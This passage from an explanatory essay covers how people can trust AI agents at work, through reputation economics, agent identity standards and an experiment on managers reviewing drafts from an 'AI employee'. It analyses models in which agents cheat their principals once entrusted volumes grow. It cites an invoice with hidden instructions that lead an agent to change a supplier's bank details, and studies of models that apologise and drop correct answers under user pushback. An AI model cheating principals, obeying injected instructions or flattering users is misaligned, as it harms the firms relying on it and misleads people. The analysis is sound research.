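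If the holder can build an equally good reputation after two periods without income, the loss is only 10 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 17.1. A one-time gain of 50 from cheating exceeds this loss, though it would not exceed a permanent one. To deter cheating when the loss is temporary, a new identity would have to cost more than 50 − 17.1 = 32.9. Cheating would also be deterred if rebuilding took at least eight periods.

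Someone who can return under a new identity can also cheat again. If new identities are free, endlessly repeating a cycle of cheating and then rebuilding for two periods is worth about 221, counting the current period, compared with 100 for permanent honesty. Poor detection also makes cheating more attractive. If only half of all acts of cheating are ever connected to the name, the expected loss from a permanent ban falls from 90 to 45, which is less than the gain of 50 from cheating.

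A person finds it hard to start again under a new name because their exam certificates, references and tax records carry the old one, whereas an agent may need only a new account. The problem predates AI agents, and Friedman and Resnick discussed it in "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (2001). The usual defence is to distrust every newcomer, which makes a new name less useful to a cheat but also burdens honest newcomers.

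### When a better reputation raises the temptation

The illustration keeps the gain from cheating fixed at 50, but in practice people entrust more to someone with a better record. A firm whose agent has paid small invoices correctly for a year may let it pay large ones. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) build a model around this effect in *Tempting the Agent*.

In their model, an agent's reputation has a score, *F*, and a maturity, *M*, which measures how much evidence supports the score. Both run from 0 to 1. Together they determine *v*, the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent. In each period the agent either works honestly or cheats. Honest work earns a fee *f* on each unit of business, and the agent chooses how much to spend on quality, which improves its future score. Cheating captures a share *θ* of the business at once, but the agent pays a re-entry cost *κ* and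 continues from a worse position. If *β* is the weight on next period's income, the value of a reputation is the larger of these two amounts:

- honesty: *fv* − cost of quality + *β* × (value of the reputation after honest work)
- cheating: *θv* − *κ* + *β* × (value of the reputation after cheating)

A better reputation raises *v*, which increases both the future fees and the amount available to steal. Which effect is stronger depends on the parameter values. Gatta and colleagues find that, in the limiting case where reputations hardly change from one job to the next, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if *θ* is greater than *f*/(1 − *β*).

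Their baseline values are *θ* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.06, so an agent that handles 100 per period can earn 6 in fees or take 70. With *β* = 0.9, the fees are worth 6/0.1 = 60 in total, less than the 70. With *β* = 0.95, they are worth 120, and a better reputation makes the agent safer. With *β* = 0.9 and the baseline re-entry cost, their formula implies that cheating pays once the agent handles more than about 45% of the largest possible volume. In the limiting case, a cheat who restarts stays at the bottom for good, so even a permanent loss of reputation can fail to deter an agent whose reputation has attracted enough money.

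One remedy is a stake, a deposit the agent forfeits if it cheats. Suppose the agent must deposit 20 for every 100 it handles, and tying up the money costs 3% of the deposit per period. Cheating now yields 50. Honest income falls from 6 to 5.4 per period, which is worth 54, slightly more than cheating. When Gatta and colleagues solved the model numerically with these costs, stakes of up to 30% eventually removed every case where cheating paid. But stakes also make honest business less profitable, and in their model honest agents respond by spending less on quality.

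In the numerical results, forcing a known cheat to start again with no history generally deterred more cheating than adding a bad rating to its existing record. If each new rating counts for 10% of the score, a rating of zero lowers a score of 0.9 only to 0.81, and the cheat keeps a long history that still attracts customers. The comparison assumes that the market can force the restart. A cheat that could choose would keep its old name whenever its damaged reputation was still worth more than a new one.

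These results come from a model and include no data from real agents. Ratings in the model contain no random errors, and nobody fakes them. The argument shows that a good record alone doesn't make a large transfer of money safe, but it doesn't estimate how often agents will cheat.

### Whose incentive is at stake

The cheat in the model looks ahead and wants money. It is unclear whether that describes software. Gatta and colleagues refer at one point to "the agent or the entity controlling it". The distinction between agent and controlling entity matters a great deal, because the budget agent's fees go to its vendor.

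*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) shows how hard it is to give agents themselves a reason to protect their reputations. The paper, which reports no experiments, proposes a blockchain-based economy in which agents could own assets and pledge their reputations as collateral, so that defaulting would damage an agent's reputation. But Xu writes that machines have "no autonomous drive for survival or prosperity". If that is right, the penalty deters only a person or firm that profits from the agent. A developer could train an agent to protect its rating, and it might then behave much as if it had something to lose, but whoever controls the agent could change that objective later. Proposals to hold agents themselves liable face the same difficulty.

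So the identity that needs to last is mainly that of the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. A well-known vendor can't easily shed its name, and it would lose contracts if its agent left leases out of a hundred customers' budgets. It has much less incentive to prevent one omission at one firm, because its reputation depends on all its customers and products. The worst case in the illustration is an anonymous operator who runs fifty agents under fifty names and can replace any of them with almost no effort.

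### Identifiers, credentials and registries

Several proposals would give agents something like an employee number, a letter of authority and an entry in a professional register. Suppose the budget agent needs next year's prices from a logistics company's agent.

The firm must first give its agent its own identifier. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 Gravitee survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. If the agent logs in with the manager's password, the logistics company can't tell whether she or the software placed an order. A system called SPIFFE avoids this problem by issuing short-lived certificates to running programs. It first checks details such as which software image a program comes from, so that another program on the same machine can't get the certificate just by requesting it.

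The agent also needs a credential that shows who authorized it to act. In one design, the firm's login server issues a token that identifies the manager and the agent in separate fields, and the logistics company can check both. The token can limit the agent to requesting prices. The agent can also sign each request with a secret key, so that a stolen token is useless without the key.

If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the second should get no more authority than the first had, but this becomes hard to verify as the chain gets longer. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised an action at the third or fourth handover. A manager who approved a request for prices might then find that an unfamiliar program had signed a lease.

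Finally, the logistics company may want to look up an agent it has never dealt with. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the public blockchain Ethereum. It provides three registries for such lookups. One lists agents and the addresses that control them, another collects customers' feedback, and the third holds technical proofs, for example about the hardware an agent runs on. The standard sets no formula for combining feedback into one score, so two marketplaces can rate the same agent differently.

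An entry in such a registry can last forever without identifying anyone who could be sued. Gatta and colleagues call this protocol identity, as opposed to economic identity, and say that ERC-8004 provides only protocol identity. Xu suggests adding negative credentials, which are signed statements that an agent has misbehaved. These would help against a principal who can't easily discard the agent, but other principals would mostly just stop using the names that had been marked.

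Much of the information in such systems also comes from the agents' operators. Google's A2A protocol, for example, has each agent publish a card with its skills and contact address. The operator can sign the card to show that nobody has altered it, but no independent party checks its claims. The manager would expect independent confirmation of the analyst's accounting qualification.

### Version histories and results by task

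A stable identifier lets people collect results under one name, which is harmful if the system behind the name has changed. One proposal in the review by Otsuka and colleagues includes a digital fingerprint of the model and its software version in the identifier, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity.

Starting a new track record whenever the model's fingerprint changes is too strict for a product with weekly updates, because fixing one minor bug would erase a year of good results. It is also too lax, since new instructions or a new data source can change an agent's behaviour without changing the fingerprint. It would be more practical to keep one identifier for the principal and the product, and file each result under the version, the instructions and the type of task. A manager could then see, for example, that the current version has completed only twelve budgets, even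 if earlier versions completed many more.

Results by task matter because an overall score can hide failures on the tasks a user cares about. Suppose an agent gets 960 of 970 routine expense lines in a budget right, but only 20 of 30 lines about leases. Its overall accuracy is 98%, while its accuracy on leases is 67%. Xu makes the same point about reputations and proposes a separate profile for each type of task.

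Dividing the record also leaves less evidence in each part. A thousand jobs spread evenly over four versions and ten kinds of task leave 25 for each combination, far short of the 59 that the manager wanted. She must then decide how similar two versions are, which she can't determine from the record. Vendors could mislead her with accurate data by counting only the easy jobs.

Firms can, however, test an updated agent on old jobs, which they can't do with an analyst. They can give the new version last year's ledgers, compare its budget with what happened, and repeat this for ten earlier years. The results replace some of the evidence that the update made obsolete. Old jobs are a fair test only if the new ones resemble them and the vendor has not trained the model on the answers. They are less useful for testing an agent that negotiates or sends messages, because other people would have replied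 differently to different messages.

### Keeping the principal hidden

Tying every agent to a named principal would strengthen incentives but would also reveal to every website who is behind each agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system meant to avoid that disclosure. The preprint predates the system's launch, expected in the third quarter of 2026, and contains no results from public use.

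Take a self-employed bookkeeper who runs an agent. The system works as follows:

1. She proves her identity to a service of the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a face check. She does this once, however many agents she runs.
2. The ministry's service gives the State Information Center (SIC), a body under China's economic planning agency, a reference number for her but not her name.
3. She registers her agent's public key with the SIC. The SIC issues a credential showing that a verified person stands behind the agent.
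4. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on the credential. The service checks the proof and keeps it as evidence.
5. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can order the SIC to hand over the reference number and then order the ministry to match it to a name.

The ministry holds the bookkeeper's identity, and the SIC holds the record of her agents. Connecting her to her agents requires both records, so neither institution can do it alone, and neither can a hacker who breaks into only one of them. Registration is voluntary under present law, but agents will need it to use services that require it.

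He and colleagues, who helped build the system, acknowledge its weaknesses. Both bodies belong to the same state, which can compel them, and no technical barrier blocks an improper request. The bookkeeper would not learn that someone had identified her. No overseer can currently combine the two bodies' logs to review a complete trace, because doing so would reveal the information the system keeps separate. They concede that a cryptographic scheme requiring several parties to cooperate would resist abuse better, though in practice the state would probably appoint those parties too. They leave open whether Chinese courts credibly limit such requests, and the system's value as protection against the state depends on whether they do.

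Tracing can also lead to the wrong person, because a fraudster could pay someone to pass the face check and then register any number of agents in that person's name. Agents that work under a parent agent can share its key, so a trace would identify the group but not the agent that acted. A customer cheated by the bookkeeper's agent can't find out who the bookkeeper is without starting a legal process, which may not be worth it for a small loss.

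Under this design, services see a stable identifier for each agent but nothing that connects one person's agents, so a platform that bans an agent can't stop its owner from returning with another. He and colleagues acknowledge that good and bad records can't build up across a principal's agents. They defend the design by arguing that a damaged reputation does not compensate a victim, whereas a legally traceable person might. That priority is reasonable for serious fraud. But ordinary carelessness rarely reaches a court, and people discourage it in each other mainly through reputation, which this design greatly weakens.

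The SIC could partly repair this, since it can see which agents share a reference number. It is already technically able to cut off all of one person's agents without knowing the person's name, on a formal request from an authorised government agency. Who counts as authorised, and how a blocked person could appeal, remains undecided.

### The state of standards

The review by Otsuka and colleagues, published in April 2026, assessed ten standards, drafts and guidance documents. It rated only one entry, SPIFFE together with the related WIMSE work, as ready for use, and that entry covers identity but not permission. The review rated OAuth 2.0, the common method for letting one application act for a user in another, as "partial" because it handles one handover well but longer chains badly. An early internet draft that would combine the existing pieces still had the placeholder "TODO Security"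 in place of a security analysis.

The review groups the remaining problems into five gaps:

- Existing checks can't establish whether an agent is still pursuing its principal's purpose.
- Nobody can reliably trace authority through a long chain of agents.
- A credential doesn't prove that only one copy of an agent is using it.
- Organisations often can't see what their agents do, and strict rules may push staff towards unapproved ones.
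- Verifying every action may cost too much when agents act in very large numbers.

Otsuka and colleagues consider the gap about purpose the most fundamental. If an invoice contains hidden instructions to change a supplier's bank details, the budget agent may follow them while every credential remains valid. This is a serious weakness, but it seems harsh to count it against identity systems, since the analyst's passport doesn't prove that he means well either. The agent is easier to take control of, however, because a paragraph in an invoice is unlikely to make an honest analyst steal. The review's claim that existing identity systems have "collapsed" is also hard to reconcile with its own example of Block, a company that has combined several of these standards in production.

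Official work on AI agent identity has reached the stage of principles. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST received around 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said that standards are normally much more mature when the agency starts such a project. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them.

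Booth (2026) presented ten principles on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Under these principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent would have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary access that is easy to withdraw. Its actions would be kept in a record it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practical guide.

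If the project succeeds, the manager will be able to find out which agent acted and for whom. She will still need other evidence of how well the agent handles budgets.

### Forged records and privacy

All these schemes depend on digital signatures, which are only as trustworthy as the keys behind them. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to make access tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. The signatures on the tokens were valid, so the email systems accepted them. A thief with an agent registry's key could similarly create agents that appeared to have respectable principals.

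A principal could create false praise without stealing a key, by having a hundred of their own agents rate each other or by running many copies under one credential to multiply their votes. Marketplaces could accept ratings only from paying customers, but a principal who pays their own agent gets the money back, minus the fees. If the fee on a job worth 10 is 0.1, a hundred invented jobs with perfect ratings cost 10 in fees. That is well below 32.9, the price in the earlier illustration at which a new identity stops being worth buying. Recording ratings on a blockchain makes them hard to delete or alter, but doesn't stop false ratings from being recorded in the first place.

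Checking that ratings come from independent customers requires information about who those customers are, which creates a privacy problem. Each time an agent proves its identity, it leaves a record of when and to whom. Otsuka and colleagues point out that cryptography can hide the contents of a credential but not the pattern of its use, which can reveal in detail what a firm's agents do. A competitor who saw that the budget agent had contacted six warehouse owners in a week could guess that the lease was ending.

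Published performance records raise the same problem. A detailed entry about an error in a lease could reveal the tenant's finances, so the firm might refuse to allow it. The registry could instead publish only error totals for each task and version, but then the manager would have to trust whoever counted the errors.

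## Job titles, roles and team membership

When the finance manager has no useful record to go on, she can still use the analyst's job title. She knows that a junior financial analyst compiles budgets but does not approve them, and that someone senior should read his drafts before they leave the department. The sales director, who has never met him, can infer the same from his title, and she also knows from it whose manager to call if a figure looks wrong. The trauma teams described earlier rely on roles in much the same way.

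A job title is evidence of a person's competence because firms take some care over whom they give it to. A company that makes an incompetent bookkeeper its financial controller will suffer for the mistake, so colleagues can assume that someone checked a new controller's abilities first. Giving a title to an AI agent takes a minute and commits the firm to very little. The title may describe the agent's task accurately, but it is evidence of good work only if the firm tested the agent properly beforehand, and colleagues usually can't tell whether it did.

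### AI agents with a job description

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI employee" for an agent that an organisation has assigned a standing role, for instance by giving it access to data, a defined set of tasks or some authority to act. The technology is often the same as in an agent that a person uses as a tool.

Their invented example is Heath Ledger, which handles invoices for a finance department. It has a job title, a place on the team's workflow chart and a monthly performance review. When an invoice arrives, Heath Ledger reads the vendor, amount and due date, looks for a matching purchase order, and drafts a short memo on any discrepancies. It can ask the sender for missing documents or schedule a routine invoice for the next payment run. It cannot release the money, which needs a human manager's approval.

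This job description specifies what the agent does and who approves its work, but not how closely the approver should check it. Wiles and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. A manager who approves every packet that Heath Ledger recommends keeps formal authority but has given up most of the real authority.

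Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, recruited through a commercial network of business experts, to find out how common such arrangements are. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said AI agents appear on their company's organisation or workflow charts. The figures are a rough guide to how common the practice is, because they rely on managers' reports and people who join an expert network may not be typical of their professions.

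Firms with AI agents on their organisation charts were larger on average. Among managers who reported the practice, 31% worked in companies with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of other managers. Of those who reported it, 51% said their organisation presents AI as a teammate and 76% said it presents AI as a tool, so many hear both. They were also twice as likely as other managers to say their organisation discourages the use of AI (18%).

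### The experiment

About a week after the survey, the researchers invited the same 1,261 managers to review five documents. Finance managers received budgets, and human resources managers received job descriptions. The researchers had planted errors in every document, and managers had 20 minutes to highlight, flag and comment on as much as they could. 857 managers took part, and the researchers dropped 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813.

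Everyone in a given field saw the same documents. What differed was the account of where the drafts came from, which the researchers assigned at random:

- In the AI tool group (261 people), the manager had drafted the documents herself with a generative AI tool that she had recently started using.
- In the AI employee group (274), the drafter was ALEX-3, an AI employee who had joined her team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisation chart.
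- In the human employee group (278), it was Alex, a person with the same six months on the team and the same place on the chart.

The main measure of careful review was the F1 score, which combines two things that a reviewer can get wrong. Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags ten passages, seven of which are real errors. Her precision, the share of her flags that are correct, is 70%. Her recall, the share of the errors that she found, is 35%. The F1 score is

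2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.7 × 0.35 / 1.05 ≈ 0.47.

It is low if either part is low, so a manager can't do well by flagging everything or by flagging only the one mistake she is sure of. The managers did not do especially well, and their actual results were close to these invented figures.

The researchers also asked managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents again. Nearly all did when asking carried no penalty, so a second version of the question put tickets at stake. A manager who asked for another review gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leadership.

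### What the label changed

Across all managers, calling the drafter an AI employee instead of an AI tool made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The results were different among managers who said in the survey that their firm lists AI agents on its charts.

| Outcome | All managers: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Firms with agents on charts: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
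|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | about 0 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for a further review at a possible cost | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability assigned to oneself | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

The full sample showed no clear effect on accuracy, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a large drop across managers in general. Its standard error of 0.019 implies that the average effect on the F1 score probably lies between about −0.04 and +0.03. The estimate for further reviews is much less precise.

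In the firms with charts, the score fell by 0.07, or about 16%. Recall fell from 37% to about 30%, so a manager would find about six out of 20 errors instead of seven or eight. Precision fell by a similar number of points. Managers who were told that ALEX-3 wrote the drafts were no less confident about signing them off.

At least some of the managers behind the rise in requests for review may have sensed that they had read carelessly and sensibly asked for help. The rise looks like managers passing responsibility to others, and Wiles describes it that way in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, saying they are "kicking it down the road". But most managers had caught fewer than half of the errors, so under the rules of the game most should have asked for help. An appendix to the draft paper scores each manager on whether her choice fitted her performance. In firms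 with charts, the AI employee label raised the share who chose correctly by about 17 points.

Further reviews could make up for the poorer first reading. If a second reader catches 37% of the remaining errors, and requests for review don't depend on how well the first reader did, the two readings together catch 37% + 0.50 × 63% × 0.37, or about 49% of the errors, under the tool label. Under the employee label they catch 30% + 0.72 × 70% × 0.37, also about 49%. The firm would need 44% more second readings to get budgets of the same quality. If the second reader also read less carefully on hearing that ALEX-3 was the author, the budgets would be worse as well.

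### How firm the subgroup result is

The experiment's striking results all come from that subgroup. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, as in the survey, it had about 187 members, or about 60 for each label. The key test is whether the label's effect differs between firms with charts and other firms. This difference is significant at the 5% level for the F1 score and at the 1% level for costly requests for review. For accountability, both the shift away from the manager and the shift towards the AI system are significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence for them is weak.

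If researchers divide a sample in enough ways, they will eventually find an effect in one part of it by chance. Wiles and colleagues report four divisions: charts, daily use of AI, technology industry and firm size. If the label had no effect on accuracy anywhere, four independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one "significant" result about 19% of the time. A subgroup analysis is therefore much more convincing if the researchers committed to it before they saw the data.

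It is unclear whether the trial's analysis plan included the comparison by organisation charts. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes, the three labels and the characteristics used to balance the groups (field, frequency of reviewing and use of AI at work), but does not mention organisation charts. The attached analysis plan is not public. The draft paper calls the trial pre-registered and the comparison by charts its primary test of differences between managers, but does not state that the plan included this comparison.

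There are still reasons to take the result seriously. The managers answered the question about charts before the experiment, so the label can't have influenced their answers. The researchers also offer a theory for why charts should matter, based on work in sociology about how formal structures make a category seem legitimate. The survey's story about ALEX-3 can trigger existing habits in managers who work with an AI agent on a chart, but it is unfamiliar to those who have never seen one there. Finally, the result appeared in two different behaviours, checking and asking for help.

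But the firms that put agents on charts were not randomly assigned to do so. Their managers were more often in middle management and used AI more, and something else about them might explain their reaction. Splitting the sample by AI use, industry or firm size did not reproduce the whole pattern. Part of it did appear in firms with up to about 1,000 employees, where the label shifted between five and six points of accountability to the AI system (significant at the 1% level).

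The descriptions that managers read also differed in more than the label. The AI tool was new to the manager, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and a reader could reasonably check a newcomer's work more closely. With the tool, "you" drafted the documents, while ALEX-3 drafted them on its own. The experiment therefore tested title, tenure and delegation together. This combination is realistic, because firms that appoint AI employees tend to change all three, but the results can't show that the word "employee" caused the harm.

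These figures come from a preliminary draft from March 2026. HCAMag describes a July version with a new subtitle and the same 16% fall. ITmedia's *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？* describes a version with another subtitle and a 17% fall, in which the researchers call the pattern a "hot potato effect". Both articles report little or no effect across all managers and a clear effect in the subgroup, so the revisions do not seem to have changed the basic finding.

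### From the paper to the headlines

Many people will have heard of this study through the claim that managers catch 18% fewer errors when AI is an employee. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* and O'Donnell's (2026) *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, in MIT Technology Review, both present it this way, without mentioning the subgroup or the null result for managers as a whole. The 18% is close to the fall in recall of about 19% that the March draft reports for firms with charts. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, written for a research initiative at MIT, does report both the overall null result and the subgroup.

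Some accounts also present survey findings as experimental results. Rogelberg's Fortune article, *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026), reports that people in the AI employee group worried more about their jobs and had less trust in how their company would use AI. In the March draft, the experiment had no effect on worries about job security. The draft reports job worries and lower trust only as correlations, among managers whose leaders talk about AI as a teammate, and such firms may differ in many other ways. The confusion may not have started with journalists, since a summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues also lists damage to trust and professional identity among the findings of "a randomized experiment".

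Hsu, Bedard and Kropp, three of the four people who wrote the draft, work for the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of Boston Consulting Group. BCG's summary concludes that firms should redesign their workflows, and helping firms do so is a large part of what consultancies sell. This commercial interest is a reason to rely on the paper's tables rather than the summary, but it doesn't justify rejecting the data, especially since an AI enthusiast would be unlikely to want such an unflattering result about AI employees.

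### The accountability wedge

Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the difference between who people think is responsible and who can bear consequences. One manager they interviewed said nobody would give the AI a bad review or withhold its bonus, but an error was still "on the technology" and not on the human. Krass quotes another, whose firm has an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong, colleagues ask why Kevin made a mistake.

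In firms with charts, managers assigned the AI system 19 of the 100 accountability points when it was only a tool, and about 27 when it was ALEX-3. So they were already assigning some accountability to the software before anyone gave it a title. The organisation can't enforce the accountability those 27 points represent. If the budget leaves out the warehouse lease, the board's finance committee will still call in the manager, who may by then see the omission as partly someone else's responsibility.

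Whether the wedge explains the careless reading is less clear. Managers divided the points after they had finished the documents, so a manager who knew she had skimmed them might have assigned more blame to ALEX-3 to excuse herself. It can also be right to call the AI system partly responsible. If the agent wrote the wrong figure, the error did begin there, and the firm needs to know that to prevent the next one. The wedge becomes harmful when managers use the cause of an error to decide who has to check the work.

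Wiles told HCAMag that people blame themselves for their spreadsheet errors, but if they start calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to believe that Steve made the mistake. She adds that managers assume their organisation wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee. This second explanation fits the effect appearing only in firms with charts, since a chart is evidence that someone senior approved of the agent. It also suggests telling managers how little testing the agent has had, whereas the first explanation suggests reminding them that they answer for the budget.

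Several of the researchers' recommendations follow from the first explanation, especially that each agent should have a named human owner. *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026), a New York Times article translated in Infobae, also suggests making managers directly answerable for the errors of their AI subordinates. The experiment tested neither measure.

### Why "employee" means something else for software

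A subordinate's title alone doesn't seem to make managers less careful, because Alex the human did not have the same effect as ALEX-3. In the full sample, managers reviewed his documents about as well as the tool's. In firms with charts, they scored slightly higher on his drafts than on the tool's, but the difference is too uncertain to mean much. These results don't support press accounts, including those by Krass and HCAMag, that say managers review humans' work most carefully.

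The draft separately compares the AI employee with the human one and concludes that managers treat them differently. This comparison uses the same regression as the main analysis with a different reference group, and its key coefficients are identical to the last digit. It also assumes that the human label has the same effect in firms with and without charts. It therefore restates the subgroup result and adds no independent support.

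The share of managers willing to give feedback or coaching rose by about eight points, from an already high 85%, when the drafter was a human employee, but hardly changed when it was an AI employee. Managers were also about 25 points more likely to recommend giving the human some authority to make decisions without supervision, but calling ALEX-3 an employee produced no significant increase. ALEX-3 therefore got less checking than a tool in some firms, but not the additional coaching or discretion that usually come with a job.

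Teammates normally expect commitment from each other. A manager who coaches an analyst expects him in return to do better next year and to warn her when a task is beyond him, and he accepts her criticism because he expects her to defend him in front of the board. She may reasonably be reluctant to coach an AI agent, since what she teaches it can vanish with the next session or update. But trying to teach a subordinate is one of the ordinary ways a supervisor learns what he is bad at, and she loses it if she doesn't coach the agent.

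Supervising is also a role, with its own rank and pay. Clark (2026), in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*, points out that many firms grade managers by how many people report to them, and that nobody has settled how to count agents. Kit Krugman, head of personnel at the software company Altana, told her that if everyone manages agents, one could argue that everyone has management responsibilities and should be paid for them. Brian Elliott, a former executive at Google and Slack, said he can run no more than two or three agents at once. Clark also notes that agents tend to fail without the crash or error message that people expect from software.

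An organisation chart that places ten agents under one manager indicates that she supervises them, and the sales director may rely on their figures for that reason. If the manager can follow only three of the agents, the chart is misleading about the other seven. Charts for human staff can be just as misleading when a manager has too many reports, but a neglected analyst, unlike a neglected agent, will eventually complain.

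### Colleagues who do not know that a teammate is an AI

A human name and an email address can hide the fact that a colleague is an AI. Krass describes HurumoAI, a company that the journalist Evan Ratliff set up half in jest, in which he is the only human. His AI co-founders, Kyle Law and Megan Flores, have their own email addresses. A supplier who gets a message from Megan Flores would naturally assume that she can be embarrassed, remembers last month's call and will be in trouble if she breaks a promise.

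Even people who are told who or what did the work may not take it in. After the review task, Wiles and colleagues asked managers who had first drafted the documents. About 89% of the AI employee group answered correctly, compared with 76% of the tool group and 74% of the human employee group. Roughly a quarter of the managers who had read that Alex was a human hire could not say so at most half an hour or so later, or perhaps did not believe it. The odd name ALEX-3 seems to have helped those who saw it remember. Such misunderstandings would also make real differences between the groups look smaller.

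Concealing that an agent is an AI can harm a team when colleagues need to check its work. In the budget case, a colleague who takes the agent for a person will apply the wrong tests, for instance by reading a quick, detailed reply as a sign that somebody has looked into the matter. The prisoner's dilemma experiment described earlier, where bots lost their advantage once players knew about them, gives a firm that cares only about smooth collaboration some reason to conceal the agent's identity, but the game had fixed rules and players had nothing to check.

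### Whether to call an AI system a teammate

Advocates of the employee model care mostly about the duties and oversight that come with a job. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, argues that firms should treat agents less like new technology and more like employees, with defined roles, clear limits, explicit accountability and regular evaluation. He argues that this helps leaders decide which work belongs to people and which to machines, and makes staff more willing to accept agents. Stable roles may also help with teamwork. If predictable roles help trauma teams, an agent that keeps to one role, announces what it is about to do and hands over its work when expected should be easier to work with than one whose behavior changes with each prompt.

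Critics object to what the word "teammate" implies. O'Donnell calls the employee label a branding exercise that doesn't make software any better suited to its job and is convenient when something goes wrong. The economist Daron Acemoglu told him that companies market agents as replacements for people when they should be improving what people can do. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long argued that designers should build powerful tools that people control and drop the idea of the machine as a teammate.

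Job titles also bundle tasks in a way that may not suit software. O'Donnell describes a Stanford project that asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations which parts of their work they wanted AI to do. Law clerks liked the idea of AI checking that cases were progressing. Sales representatives did not want it to verify customers' credit ratings, although technical experts considered that task very suitable for AI. An agent with the title "sales representative" would presumably take on both the tasks workers want AI to do and those they don't, while a firm choosing tools one task at a time could take those preferences into account.

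The label can also put people off. According to Rogelberg, the software company Lattice announced in 2024 that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human workers, then withdrew some of their "rights" after protests. One manager told Wiles's team that putting AI on the organisation chart is likely to make staff feel replaceable. The experiment included managers who read about an AI tool and whose firms had no agents on their charts. Of these, 58% said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, but only 33% said the same about having an AI agent on the chart.

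Wiles's experiment supports the critics on one point but leaves most of the dispute open. Firms give increased adoption as one of their main reasons for calling AI an employee, but the label did not increase managers' intention to adopt it. However, about 90% of these managers already wanted to adopt AI tools, which left little room for an increase, and a more sceptical workforce might respond to the label more or less favourably. Since ALEX-3's documents were identical to the tool's, the experiment also did not test whether an agent that behaves more like a teammate is better to work with.

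The two sides agree more than they appear to. Kropp told Rogelberg that he and his colleagues do not advise firms against naming agents or putting them on charts, as long as the firms manage the effect on everyone else. Fuller wants humans to keep responsibility for oversight and risk. Firms can apply every practical measure on his list, from written limits to regular evaluation, to software with a plain name such as "invoice matching, version 4". They can also tell the finance manager what she needs to know without calling the budget agent Alex: what the agent may do, how often it gets leases wrong and that she has to check them.

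An experiment could separate the two ideas by giving two groups of managers the same tool, with the same written scope and known error rates, but giving the tool a human name and a place on the organization chart only in the second group. If the second group still checked the tool's work less, the name and the place on the chart would be the cause. If both groups checked equally well, firms could name their agents as they liked, and the harm in Wiles's subgroup would seem more likely to result from handing over work without saying who has to read it.

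## Explanations, apologies and recovery after a mistake

Suppose the firm discovers the missing warehouse lease in March, when the landlord writes to ask about the new rent. If the analyst drafted the budget, he might admit to the manager that he left the lease out. He explains that he listed costs from the invoices in the ledger, but the landlord's invoices go to the property department. He apologises, adds the firm's contract register to his checklist, and consults it next year without a reminder.

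The manager learns something different from each step. His admission suggests that he will tell her about his next error too, though it would have been stronger evidence if he had come to her before the landlord wrote. She can use his explanation to decide where else to look, because the building insurance may be missing for the same reason. By apologising, he accepts that the error was his and loses some standing. The new checklist makes a repeat less likely, and because he will remember the mistake, she won't need to have the same conversation with him next year.

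An agent can produce most of this in a few seconds. It might write that it apologises for the oversight, that it relied on the ledger without consulting the contract register, and that it will include lease renewals from now on. Each statement is weaker evidence than the analyst's version, for reasons researchers have partly measured.

### Admissions and apologies

An analyst who admits an error has usually rechecked the work, because he has no reason to take the blame for a mistake he didn't make, but a language model may admit an error simply because the user objected. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, illustrate this with a model that correctly names London as the capital of the UK, then apologises and switches to Edinburgh when the user contradicts it.

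In one study, 14 models each answered 2,310 scripted challenges, and another language model classified the 32,340 replies. About 33% of the replies contained an apology. The models kept their original claim in 59% of the replies with an apology and 68% of those without one, so an apology is only weak evidence that a model has changed its position. Apologies also became more common as the challenges were worded more strongly, appearing in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones.

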